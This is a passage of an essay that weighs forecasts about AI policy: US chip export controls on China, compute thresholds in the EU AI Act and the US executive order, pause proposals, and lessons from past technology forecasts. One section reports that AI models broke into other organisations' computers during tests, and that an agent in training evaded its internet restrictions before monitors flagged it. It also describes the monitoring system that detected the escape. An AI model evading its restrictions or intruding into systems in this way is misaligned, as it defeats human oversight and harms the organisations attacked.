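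The evidence therefore gives no good reason to trust or distrust a forecast of AI progress because of its author's views on oversight. It is thin for both supporters and opponents of intervention, and thinnest for opponents, few of whom have made forecasts specific enough to score. Sarma and colleagues found that the field has few forecasts with known outcomes and no independent checks on its most influential models. A proper test would record forecasters' policy views before the outcomes are known, then compare their accuracy on the same questions.

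## Predicted and observed effects of intervening in AI development

Forecasts about the effects of intervening in AI development are harder to check than forecasts of benchmark scores, because nobody can observe what a model would have scored if a government had acted differently. People have made forecasts about three kinds of intervention: American limits on chip sales to China, laws that apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and pauses in training. Few of these forecasts included a number or a date.

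### Chip sales to China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the goal as slowing Chinese progress in AI. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". He didn't say how large a lead the controls would bring, so nobody can score his statement as a forecast.

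Opponents predicted that the export controls would make China self-reliant sooner. In January 2023 Peter Wennink, who then ran the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, said that China would eventually develop any machines it couldn't buy. Two years later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and claimed to have trained it for just $6 million. A Brookings Institution article cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to do more with less computing power.

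DeepSeek's success was weaker evidence than it seemed of what Chinese engineers can do without advanced chips. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the company used Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with the first version of the export controls. American officials closed this loophole by banning the H800 in October 2023.

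So far China hasn't become self-reliant in chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, largely because of the controls. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. American chips will probably still supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. Wennink gave no date for his prediction, so it may still come true.

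Chinese companies get American chips in several ways. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that are normally used for gaming and design and fall just under the legal limit. One smuggling network relabeled top AI chips with an invented brand and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. Researchers have found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models which suggest that developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

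The biggest route is renting chips in other countries, which the rules allowed until November 2026. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

Enforcement has worked in at least one place. When the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some buyers may have switched to another route, so total Chinese purchases probably fell by less.

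### How far behind is China?

The gap between Chinese and American models, measured in months, has stayed fairly steady. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

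Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap in test scores between American and Chinese AI models has "closed almost completely", and Business Today (2026) gives the report's figure for the American lead in March as 2.7%. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an analyst's estimate of 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year.

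Both measurements can be right. Suppose the best American model scored 70 on a test a year ago, 81 six months ago and 83 today. A Chinese model that scores 81 today is 2% behind in score and six months behind in time. Scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, and the 3% figure comes from a test on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. On a broader index in November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American model 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, though the index had recently changed its method.

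The figure in months is more useful to someone deciding whether to slow down, but it is easy to misread. *How far behind are open models?* explains that such figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, not how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. If Chinese companies lose access to chips, catching up to that level could take them much longer than the measured lag.

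### What the controls caused

The seven-month gap doesn't show whether the controls worked, because Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls, and includes no gap from before them.

The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, which researchers estimate should put China about 13 months behind, twice the actual gap. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to distillation, in which a company asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap and helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also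 credit greater efficiency for the narrowing gap.

If these estimates are right, the controls kept China short of chips, and its companies made up part of the loss by copying. But Chinese companies would have fewer chips than American ones even without the controls, because they have less money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Nobody knows how much of the shortage the controls caused.

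Opponents also warned that the controls would harm American chip makers by cutting the sales that pay for their research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a 2024 study of 30 firms that found no harm to innovation.

### Rules that kept changing

Forecasts about the controls are hard to score partly because the American government changed the rules so often:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and chip-making machines |
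| October 2023 | Officials close loopholes |
| December 2024 | Further limits on machines, and a ban on selling China the fast memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets limits for countries worldwide, but the government never enforces it |
| January 2026 | Officials begin approving some sales of Nvidia's H200 |
| November 2026 | Companies need a licence to supply large data centres abroad that rent chips to Chinese firms |

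Forecasts of what strict controls would do assume that the controls stay in place, but strict controls never lasted long. Covid modellers had the same problem when events departed from their scenarios.

China's government also unexpectedly held up imports of American chips. By May 2026 American officials had licensed the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to Chinese-linked firms, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). But Beijing wanted its companies to use domestic chips, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s ended up waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia stopped shipping them in November. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until that month, had argued that selling to China would keep Chinese developers using American technology,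 but he couldn't make Beijing accept the chips.

Export controls have spread from chips to AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company couldn't sort users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans.

The November 2026 rule has already produced testable forecasts. It requires a licence to supply any data centre that gives firms from China and certain other countries access to more than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese gap could grow to nine months as access to both rented chips and distillation shrinks. If it does, it will be hard to tell whether reduced access to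 chips or to distillation was responsible.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The studies of environmental regulation found that companies often overestimate what a rule will cost, but Nvidia had a reason to make the cost sound small because it had investors to reassure.

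### What a compute threshold assumes

Regulators can't test every AI model for dangerous abilities, so policymakers chose a quick way to select which ones to examine, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its developer.

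These compute thresholds rely on scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably as developers train them with more computation and data. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds a simple but imprecise way to select models for closer examination. Supporters expected the models above a threshold to be the most capable and therefore the most likely to be dangerous.

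The computer scientist Sara Hooker predicted in 2024 that regulatory thresholds based on the computation used to train AI models would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between computation and risk was uncertain and changing quickly.

### The models that the thresholds caught and missed

Epoch AI has estimated the training computation of several well-known models and scored them on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

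| Model | Released | Training operations | Index score | Above EU line? | Above former US line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 | No | No |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | No |
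| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 | No | No |

(The operations for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are especially uncertain.)

No publicly known model had exceeded the American threshold when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 four weeks later. If the order had survived, it would have covered Grok 3 but not GPT-5, which scored 11 points higher and used about a fifth as much computation.

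The European threshold did better because it covered the strongest model in the table. But it did not cover Kimi K2 Thinking, by the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored only five points below GPT-5. The best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so five points is about four months of progress. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

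The two trends Cotra tried to forecast, in computation and in algorithms, both weaken a fixed threshold over time. Training computation has been growing tenfold in less than two years, so a threshold that only the largest model crosses today will soon cover ordinary models. Epoch AI estimates that at least seven models from four companies were above the European threshold by the end of 2025, and it has no estimates for many of the strongest models. At the recent pace of improvement in algorithms, a developer who needed 10²⁵ operations for a given ability would need only about a ninth of that two years later, and could drop below the threshold with an equally capable model.

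Reasoning models have made this worse because they use extra computation to work through each problem before answering, and the thresholds don't count that computation. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

*Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing threshold rule attaches duties to the computation a model uses after training. An ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts at each question. The European rule does count the extra training that teaches a model to reason, because it covers all training computation.

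The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), thinks that using more computation per question could make regulation based on training compute unworkable. He acknowledges that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more computation per question doesn't help. He suggests keeping the training threshold at 10²⁶ operations for most models and adding a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models whose further training lets them benefit from long reasoning. The lower threshold would probably have covered DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but also many weaker models.

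Hooker's criticism of the proxy has held up well, but nobody has shown that the thresholds failed to reduce risk, because the laws have had little time to work. The Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing their models for dangerous abilities before the European duties began, so it would be hard to tell which tests the law caused.

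The AI Safety Institute was one effect of the American order that outlasted it. The government set up the institute the day after Biden issued the order, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). Under Trump it became CAISI, the centre that measured DeepSeek's eight-month gap.

### The 2023 letter and the forecast of a jump

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked all AI companies in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they wouldn't, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter's signatories, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, expected companies and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety rules.

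Critics predicted that a pause in AI development would backfire by creating a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that builds up while nobody uses it for training. Sam Altman of OpenAI had used the same idea a month earlier to argue that building advanced AI sooner would make its arrival more gradual.

Suppose the computation available for training keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, and every company stops training for a year but keeps buying chips. When the pause ends, each company can immediately use 3.6 times as much computation as before. That is as much as it would have had without the pause, so the pause causes no lasting delay in computing power. If companies buy fewer chips during the pause, so that available computation grows only 1.9-fold, the jump is smaller and they end up six months behind where they would have been.

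The forecast depends on what companies do with their money during a pause. They would probably keep buying many chips, because they also need them to run existing models for customers. But engineers learn to train large models partly by training medium-sized ones, so companies might not be able to use all the extra computation as soon as the pause ends.

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major company did, so there was no test of whether a pause would have produced good safety rules, as supporters hoped, or a sudden jump in capabilities once training resumed, as critics warned.

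### The company pauses of 2026

Companies paused some AI development in 2026 after their own models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. It resumed part of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold. According to the Chinese news report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), Altman said that OpenAI would act if abilities were advancing faster than safety, but he still expected to release a new model soon.

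OpenAI used the time to add a monitoring system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. It estimated that monitoring would use about 20% as much computation as the monitored models themselves.

The new system was soon tested when an AI agent in training got round its internet restrictions on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. The monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI had met its target for detecting an escape but hadn't prevented one. It again paused training of its most capable models, resuming after eleven days on 1 October, as cash.ch's *Nach Hacks* reports. Its leading models now train on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet.

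Anthropic's response was more limited. It moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training.

These episodes show that a company can stop valuable work at short notice, even while rivals continue, and that a short pause can be useful. During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences, and they found previously unknown flaws.

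OpenAI's two-week pause provides almost no evidence about overhang. At 3.6-fold growth a year, available computation grows by only about 5% in two weeks, compared with about 90% in six months, so any jump when work resumed would be too small to notice. OpenAI also kept its products running and decided for itself when to resume, whereas a coordinated pause would require companies to agree on when to stop and what would allow them to restart. Biologists stopped together in 1974, but only a few laboratories could do their work.

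A coordinated pause would also need a way for outsiders to check that everyone had stopped, which neither OpenAI pause tested. 刘 reports that some people online suspected the August pause was marketing or a cover for disappointing results, and pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell. In October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its safeguards, but that the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

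### Could a slowdown buy a year or two?

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down, claiming that this could gain a year or two. His proposals included outside evaluators and an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*).

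He also argues, in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. On the measurements above, that lead is six to eight months. By his argument, American companies could gain a year or two by slowing down only if China slowed down too or the lead grew beyond even the forecast nine months.

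Some people in Washington wanted a bigger lead first, but when Qian asked them how far ahead would be enough, none had a clear answer. She thinks fear of losing a race drives their worry more than benchmarks do. Unless they name a figure beforehand, no measurement could show that the lead was big enough.

Amodei's limit also treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress. If distillation closes about half the gap, as the Institute for Progress estimates, Chinese companies would have less to copy when American ones slowed down, so their progress would probably slow too. A slowdown could then last longer than the present American lead before China caught up. It is hard to say how much longer, because Chinese companies could shift effort from copying to their own research, and no American slowdown has lasted long enough to show whether they would.

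## Why some forecasts and plans held and others failed

It is too early to judge most attempts to steer AI, but most of the earlier cases have known outcomes. In the table, "speed of feedback" means how soon people could find out they were wrong, and "ease of revision" means how easily they could then change course.

| Case | What people predicted | Horizon | Direction of error | Speed of feedback | Ease of revision |
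|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's main study | Elections, economic growth | Mostly 1 to 5 years | Too much change, too much confidence | Years | Easy |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1997 | Which countries would build a bomb | Up to 25 years | Specialists mostly right, too high on Iran | Decades | One-off forecast |
| *The Year 2000*, 1967 | 100 inventions | 33 years | Too many, too soon | Decades | One-off forecast |
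| Solar power | Cost | Up to 10 years | Too expensive | Yearly | Easy |
| American nuclear power | Reactors in 2000 | 25 to 38 years | Far too many | About 10 years | Hard once building starts |
| French nuclear power | Electricity demand in 2000 | 27 years | Far too high | Years | Hard, but one buyer absorbed the cost |
| Fifth Generation | A new kind of computer | 10 years | Too soon, wrong design | Mostly at the end | Hard |
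| Chip roadmap, size | Width of circuits | 15 years | Close, at first too slow | 2 to 3 years | Easy |
| Chip roadmap, speed | Clock speed | Up to 17 years | Far too fast | A few years | Easy |
| Recombinant DNA | New diseases | No date | Too high for most experiments | 3 to 5 years | Moderate |
| Ozone layer | Loss from CFCs | Decades | Too low over Antarctica | Slow, then sudden | Easy under the treaty |
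| Replacing CFCs | Cost | 2 to 5 years | 1986 too high, 1988 close or too low | Yearly | Moderate |
| AI benchmarks and revenue | Scores, sales | Months to 4 years | Mostly too low | Months | Easy |
| Chip sales to China | A longer American lead, or Chinese self-reliance | No date | Not yet known | Slow and unclear | Easy, and frequent |

Quick feedback gave forecasters a chance to adjust, but it didn't make their first forecasts right. They were badly wrong about both AI benchmarks and American reactors. With the benchmarks, they found out within months and could adjust. With reactors, the government kept paying for a breeder reactor for years after the case for it had collapsed.

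Forecasts erred in both directions. Promoters of nuclear power, the Fifth Generation and faster chips expected too much, while specialists expected too little of solar panels and AI. Lowering every expert forecast would have made the ones for solar panels and AI less accurate.

The entries in the last two columns are rough judgements. Fourteen mostly famous cases can't prove a general rule, but they can show where a general argument about foresight fails.

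### Regular surroundings and quick feedback

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they agreed on most points. They conclude that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough for the available clues to indicate what will happen and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

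Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any useful public information. In both cases, an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgment is right.

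American nuclear planning fits this account well. Utilities ordered dozens of large reactors before anyone had finished one, so nobody had feedback on cost. Chip engineers, who had a steady trend and a new roadmap every two years, forecast circuit size well. But with the same feedback they were far off on clock speed, because the trend in speed broke when they could no longer lower the voltage. Conditions that were regular for 30 years can change, and experts can't learn from past practice when that will happen.

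Some political questions seem to come with useful clues, such as whether a country has the materials for a bomb, and others don't. Kahneman and Klein go too far when they write that Tetlock's experts did no better than "untrained readers of newspapers" and that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible". The outsiders in Tetlock's study were educated professionals, and his nuclear specialists later beat the baselines on forecasts 25 years ahead, although that result depends on three countries.

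Simple rules often judge more accurately than people, in large part because they are consistent. In a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and psychology, mechanical rules were more accurate than professionals in 63, about equal in 65 and worse in eight. In one experiment, a researcher built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians judged patients. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, because they applied the same method every time.

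This probably helps explain why Moore's and Wright's laws beat surveys of energy experts. But Kahneman and Klein note that a rule needs many similar past cases, a measurable outcome, and little chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete. Solar costs met all three requirements, electricity demand seemed to meet them until the 1970s, and human hibernation met none.

For plans, both men recommend Klein's "premortem". Before a project starts, its members imagine that it has failed disastrously and spend two minutes writing down why. This might have helped the Fifth Generation committee, which did not allow for improvements in ordinary chips.

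### Popper and the knowledge nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that long-range prediction of history was impossible in principle. Mises Wire summarises his argument: the growth of knowledge influences history, nobody can scientifically predict the growth of knowledge, and so nobody can predict history. The second step carries most of the weight. If you could predict exactly what people will discover, you would already know it, and it would no longer be a future discovery. (He credited the method of his formal proof to Alan Turing, according to *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*.)

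Forecasts can underestimate both a danger and the means of fixing it when they depend on discoveries nobody has made yet. Ozone models missed the hole over Antarctica because they lacked the reactions of chlorine compounds on cloud particles, which Susan Solomon discovered in 1986. A chemist who predicted those reactions in detail in 1980 would have made her discovery six years early. RAND overestimated the cost of replacing CFCs for a similar reason, because in 1986 nobody knew how to make the main substitute commercially.

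Popper wrote that his argument excludes predicting history only "to the extent to which" the growth of knowledge may influence it. It also allows predictions that somebody will learn something. A patient can predict that her doctor will know the result of a blood test by Friday without knowing the result. Similarly, Farmer and Lafond could forecast the price of solar panels without knowing which improvements would lower it, and a forecaster could expect an AI to win an Olympiad gold medal without knowing how to build that AI.

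People also choose what to research, which makes the direction of progress easier to predict. The Adam Smith Institute's *Future Inventions* argues, against Popper, that we try to achieve the things we want and that our efforts influence what we later know. For example, thousands of engineers were trying to make solar panels cheaper, while very few people were trying to make humans hibernate.

But trends depend on conditions that forecasters may not know about. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, blames this ignorance for the unreliability of trend forecasts, and adds that the longer the forecast, the more likely something is to change. Early data often can't reveal the problem. *Technological forecasting* points out that exponential growth looks the same at first as growth towards a ceiling. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts the same way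 but can never exceed 100. After three years they are at 8 and about 7.5, but after ten they are at 1,024 and about 91.

Whether chip engineers would find a way round the voltage limit was a question about future knowledge, so Popper's argument applies to it.

### Hayek and the knowledge that planners lack

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy relies on exists only as "dispersed bits" held by separate people. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and firms everywhere use less of it, although few of them know why. To get the same result by command, a planner would have to collect facts scattered among many people.

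*Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation*, by L. Lynne Kiesling and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee in Notice & Comment, separates two problems in Hayek's work. Regulators can partly solve the problem of scattered knowledge by asking affected people for comments, but they can't find out by asking how firms will respond to a rule or what technologies will appear, because nobody knows yet.

The record supports Hayek on several points. Japan's ministry chose one design for the computer of the future and found almost no buyers for it. The chip roadmap set targets and let suppliers compete to meet them. American regulators cut CFC use with tradable permits, which let companies find substitutes that the regulators hadn't thought of.

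Nuclear power fits his argument less well. American utilities each made their own decisions, and together they ordered far too many reactors. French officials planned centrally and also built too many, but they finished them faster. Letting many people decide gives little protection against overbuilding when they all rely on the same wrong forecast of demand.

In 2026 the lawyer Jeffrey Depp drew on Hayek to argue against AI regulation. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, he writes that neither federal nor state regulators know enough "to determine what AI should become", and that regulation is "almost certain to fail on its own terms". According to his own organisation's milder summary, he doesn't want AI to exist in a regulatory vacuum and favours flexible rules.

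The usual reply is that a safety limit needs much less knowledge than an economic plan. To decide how much paint a country should make, and in which colours, a government needs to know what millions of people want, while to ban lead in paint it needs to know that lead poisons children and that painters can use something else. King's College London's *Beyond Incentives* reviews a book by the political theorist Scott Scheall, who compares policies by their "epistemic burdens", meaning how much a policymaker must know to carry them out. Hayek himself accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a government could prohibit poisonous substances and still preserve competition.

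Depp's argument is therefore strongest against plans such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed AI sovereign wealth fund, which he attacks in another essay. It is weaker against a rule that makes developers test a model's ability to break into computers before releasing it, because that rule doesn't require officials to decide what AI should become.

But regulators still need to know what to limit. Thresholds based on training computation missed a Chinese model that was only about four months behind the best one, and the 1976 NIH guidelines restricted experiments that proved harmless. The reply works best when officials can measure the danger or something closely tied to it.

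Regulators can also design rules that produce the knowledge they lack. The economist Roland Fryer, in a March 2026 *WSJ Opinion* article, writes that regulators' knowledge is always incomplete and that they should build systems that "reveal information". The price of CFC permits, for example, revealed the cost of replacing CFCs.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

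Early regulators can easily worry about the wrong thing. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that authorities once feared train passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, while neglecting the risk of boiler explosions.

Collingridge's dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. Biologists restricted recombinant DNA before they knew the risks, but within five years they had learned a good deal about them by feeding altered bacteria to mice, because the feared harm could be tested in a laboratory. CFCs were already in millions of refrigerators when governments acted, yet rich countries stopped making them within nine years of the Montreal Protocol. It helped that a modest number of companies made the gases and that substitutes could do the same jobs.

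Interventions can become hard to change too. President Carter tried to stop the Clinch River reactor in 1977, but Congress kept paying for it until 1983. Its supporters in government and industry had come to depend on the project.

Collingridge advised people to prefer choices that are cheap to correct if they turn out to be wrong. By this standard, the French and American reactor programmes were risky, since each committed billions before anyone knew how much electricity people would want. Solar panels were safer, because a government that changed its mind could stop subsidising new ones without abandoning a half-built power station.

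### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

The dispute over probabilities is sharpest for existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on estimates of this risk from AI. (They are computer scientists at Princeton.)

Forecasters can sometimes justify a probability with past cases or a theory of the process. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can calculate the risk of a huge asteroid hitting the Earth, though nobody has recorded such an impact, because they have counted thousands of small ones and understand the physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no past cases to count and no comparable theory of how societies and AI will develop. They rely on personal judgement, and their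 judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more.

Track records don't show who is right, because exaggerating tiny risks barely worsens a forecaster's ordinary scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is equally good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably, using the Brier score, that the perfect forecaster is better.

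That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both scores in nearly the same way, and about 80,000 questions would be enough with the other assumptions unchanged. Even fewer would be needed to detect the error of a forecaster who gives 1% to events with a one-in-a-million chance. If her forecasts were right, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of 300 independent events would happen. But nobody can collect 300 independent questions that resemble human extinction, so the main objection still holds.

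Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied that people who reject probabilities still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, say the risk may be "negligible", and readers will disagree about what that means. Hickman also thinks numbers are useful because people can watch them change. In December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% in late January 2022. On 9 February, a news site published an article saying Russia wouldn't invade. Metaculus users put the chance at 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

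The Ukraine example shows that a crowd can turn confusing news into a useful number, but those users were forecasting a few months ahead, with troops already gathering at the border. Hickman also suggests looking at who has been right on shorter-term AI questions. So far this hasn't helped much, because in the 2022 tournament short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk.

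*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) offers a way to express uncertainty without relying on a single probability. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. The three hidden sides might also have stars, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers measures your ignorance. Someone who had to give one probability might say 1/3, since one of the three visible sides has a star, but that number wouldn't show how little they had seen.

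Lohn applies this to a study in which people worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25% and sceptics put it at 0.1%. Both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05%, and still give these answers:

| | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |

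The implied probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by the total evidence on both sides. On these invented figures, the groups would agree on how much evidence there is for catastrophe but disagree on how much there is against it. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

Lohn's questions would help identify what a disagreement is about, but they don't make the answers more accurate. He admits that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable". The result can also vary widely with the method of calculation. If two experts have 15% and 20% confidence in a catastrophe, the Plausibility can be 4%, 32% or 100%, depending on whether an analyst treats the remaining confidence as ignorance or as evidence against a catastrophe, and on which of two standard methods she uses to combine the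 estimates.

Policymakers also need to know how much a particular rule would change the risk. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that "the probability of doom" doesn't measure this. The forecast accounts for whatever people do to prevent doom, so a low number might mean either that AI is safe or that governments will act.

### The forecast behind doing nothing

A government that decides not to regulate is also relying on a forecast. Suppose a rule would cost $2 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of disaster without it is above 0.4%. A minister who accepts those figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is implicitly forecasting a lower chance.

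Opponents of regulation also make explicit forecasts. An article from FEE, a free-market education foundation, says that the urge to regulate AI immediately "may prove more dangerous than AI itself". Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. They don't give a number, and the difficulties they describe would apply to this forecast too. On the other side, the Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* argues that a hands-off approach assumes profit-seeking companies will protect competition and privacy.

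Narayanan and Kapoor think people who want restrictions should bear the burden of proof, because a democratic state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a good reason to ask supporters of restrictions for their evidence first, and a government can't investigate every imaginable danger. But the principle is about when to use state power, and it doesn't make the forecast behind a decision not to act any more accurate.

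Inaction has a mixed record among these cases. CFC makers expected no significant ozone loss before 2000, and following their forecast would have been a serious mistake. Models that made solar power look expensive supported delay for years. But doing nothing would have been better on the breeder reactor, and probably on some of the recombinant DNA experiments that NIH restricted longest.

### Rules that people can revise

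If both action and inaction rest on doubtful forecasts, a government can choose rules that it expects to change. Kiesling and Lee argue that admitting ignorance should affect how agencies write rules, not whether they act. An agency can give a rule an expiry date, try it in one place first, or promise to review its effects. Different places can also try different rules. Florida at first let utilities build electric-car chargers at their customers' expense, then reversed the policy in 2024 because of worries about competition. California split the work between utilities and private operators, and Texas generally barred utilities from owning public chargers.

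The Montreal Protocol is the best example among these cases, and the chip roadmap worked in a similar way. Both had regular reviews, a number to check and someone with the authority to act on it.

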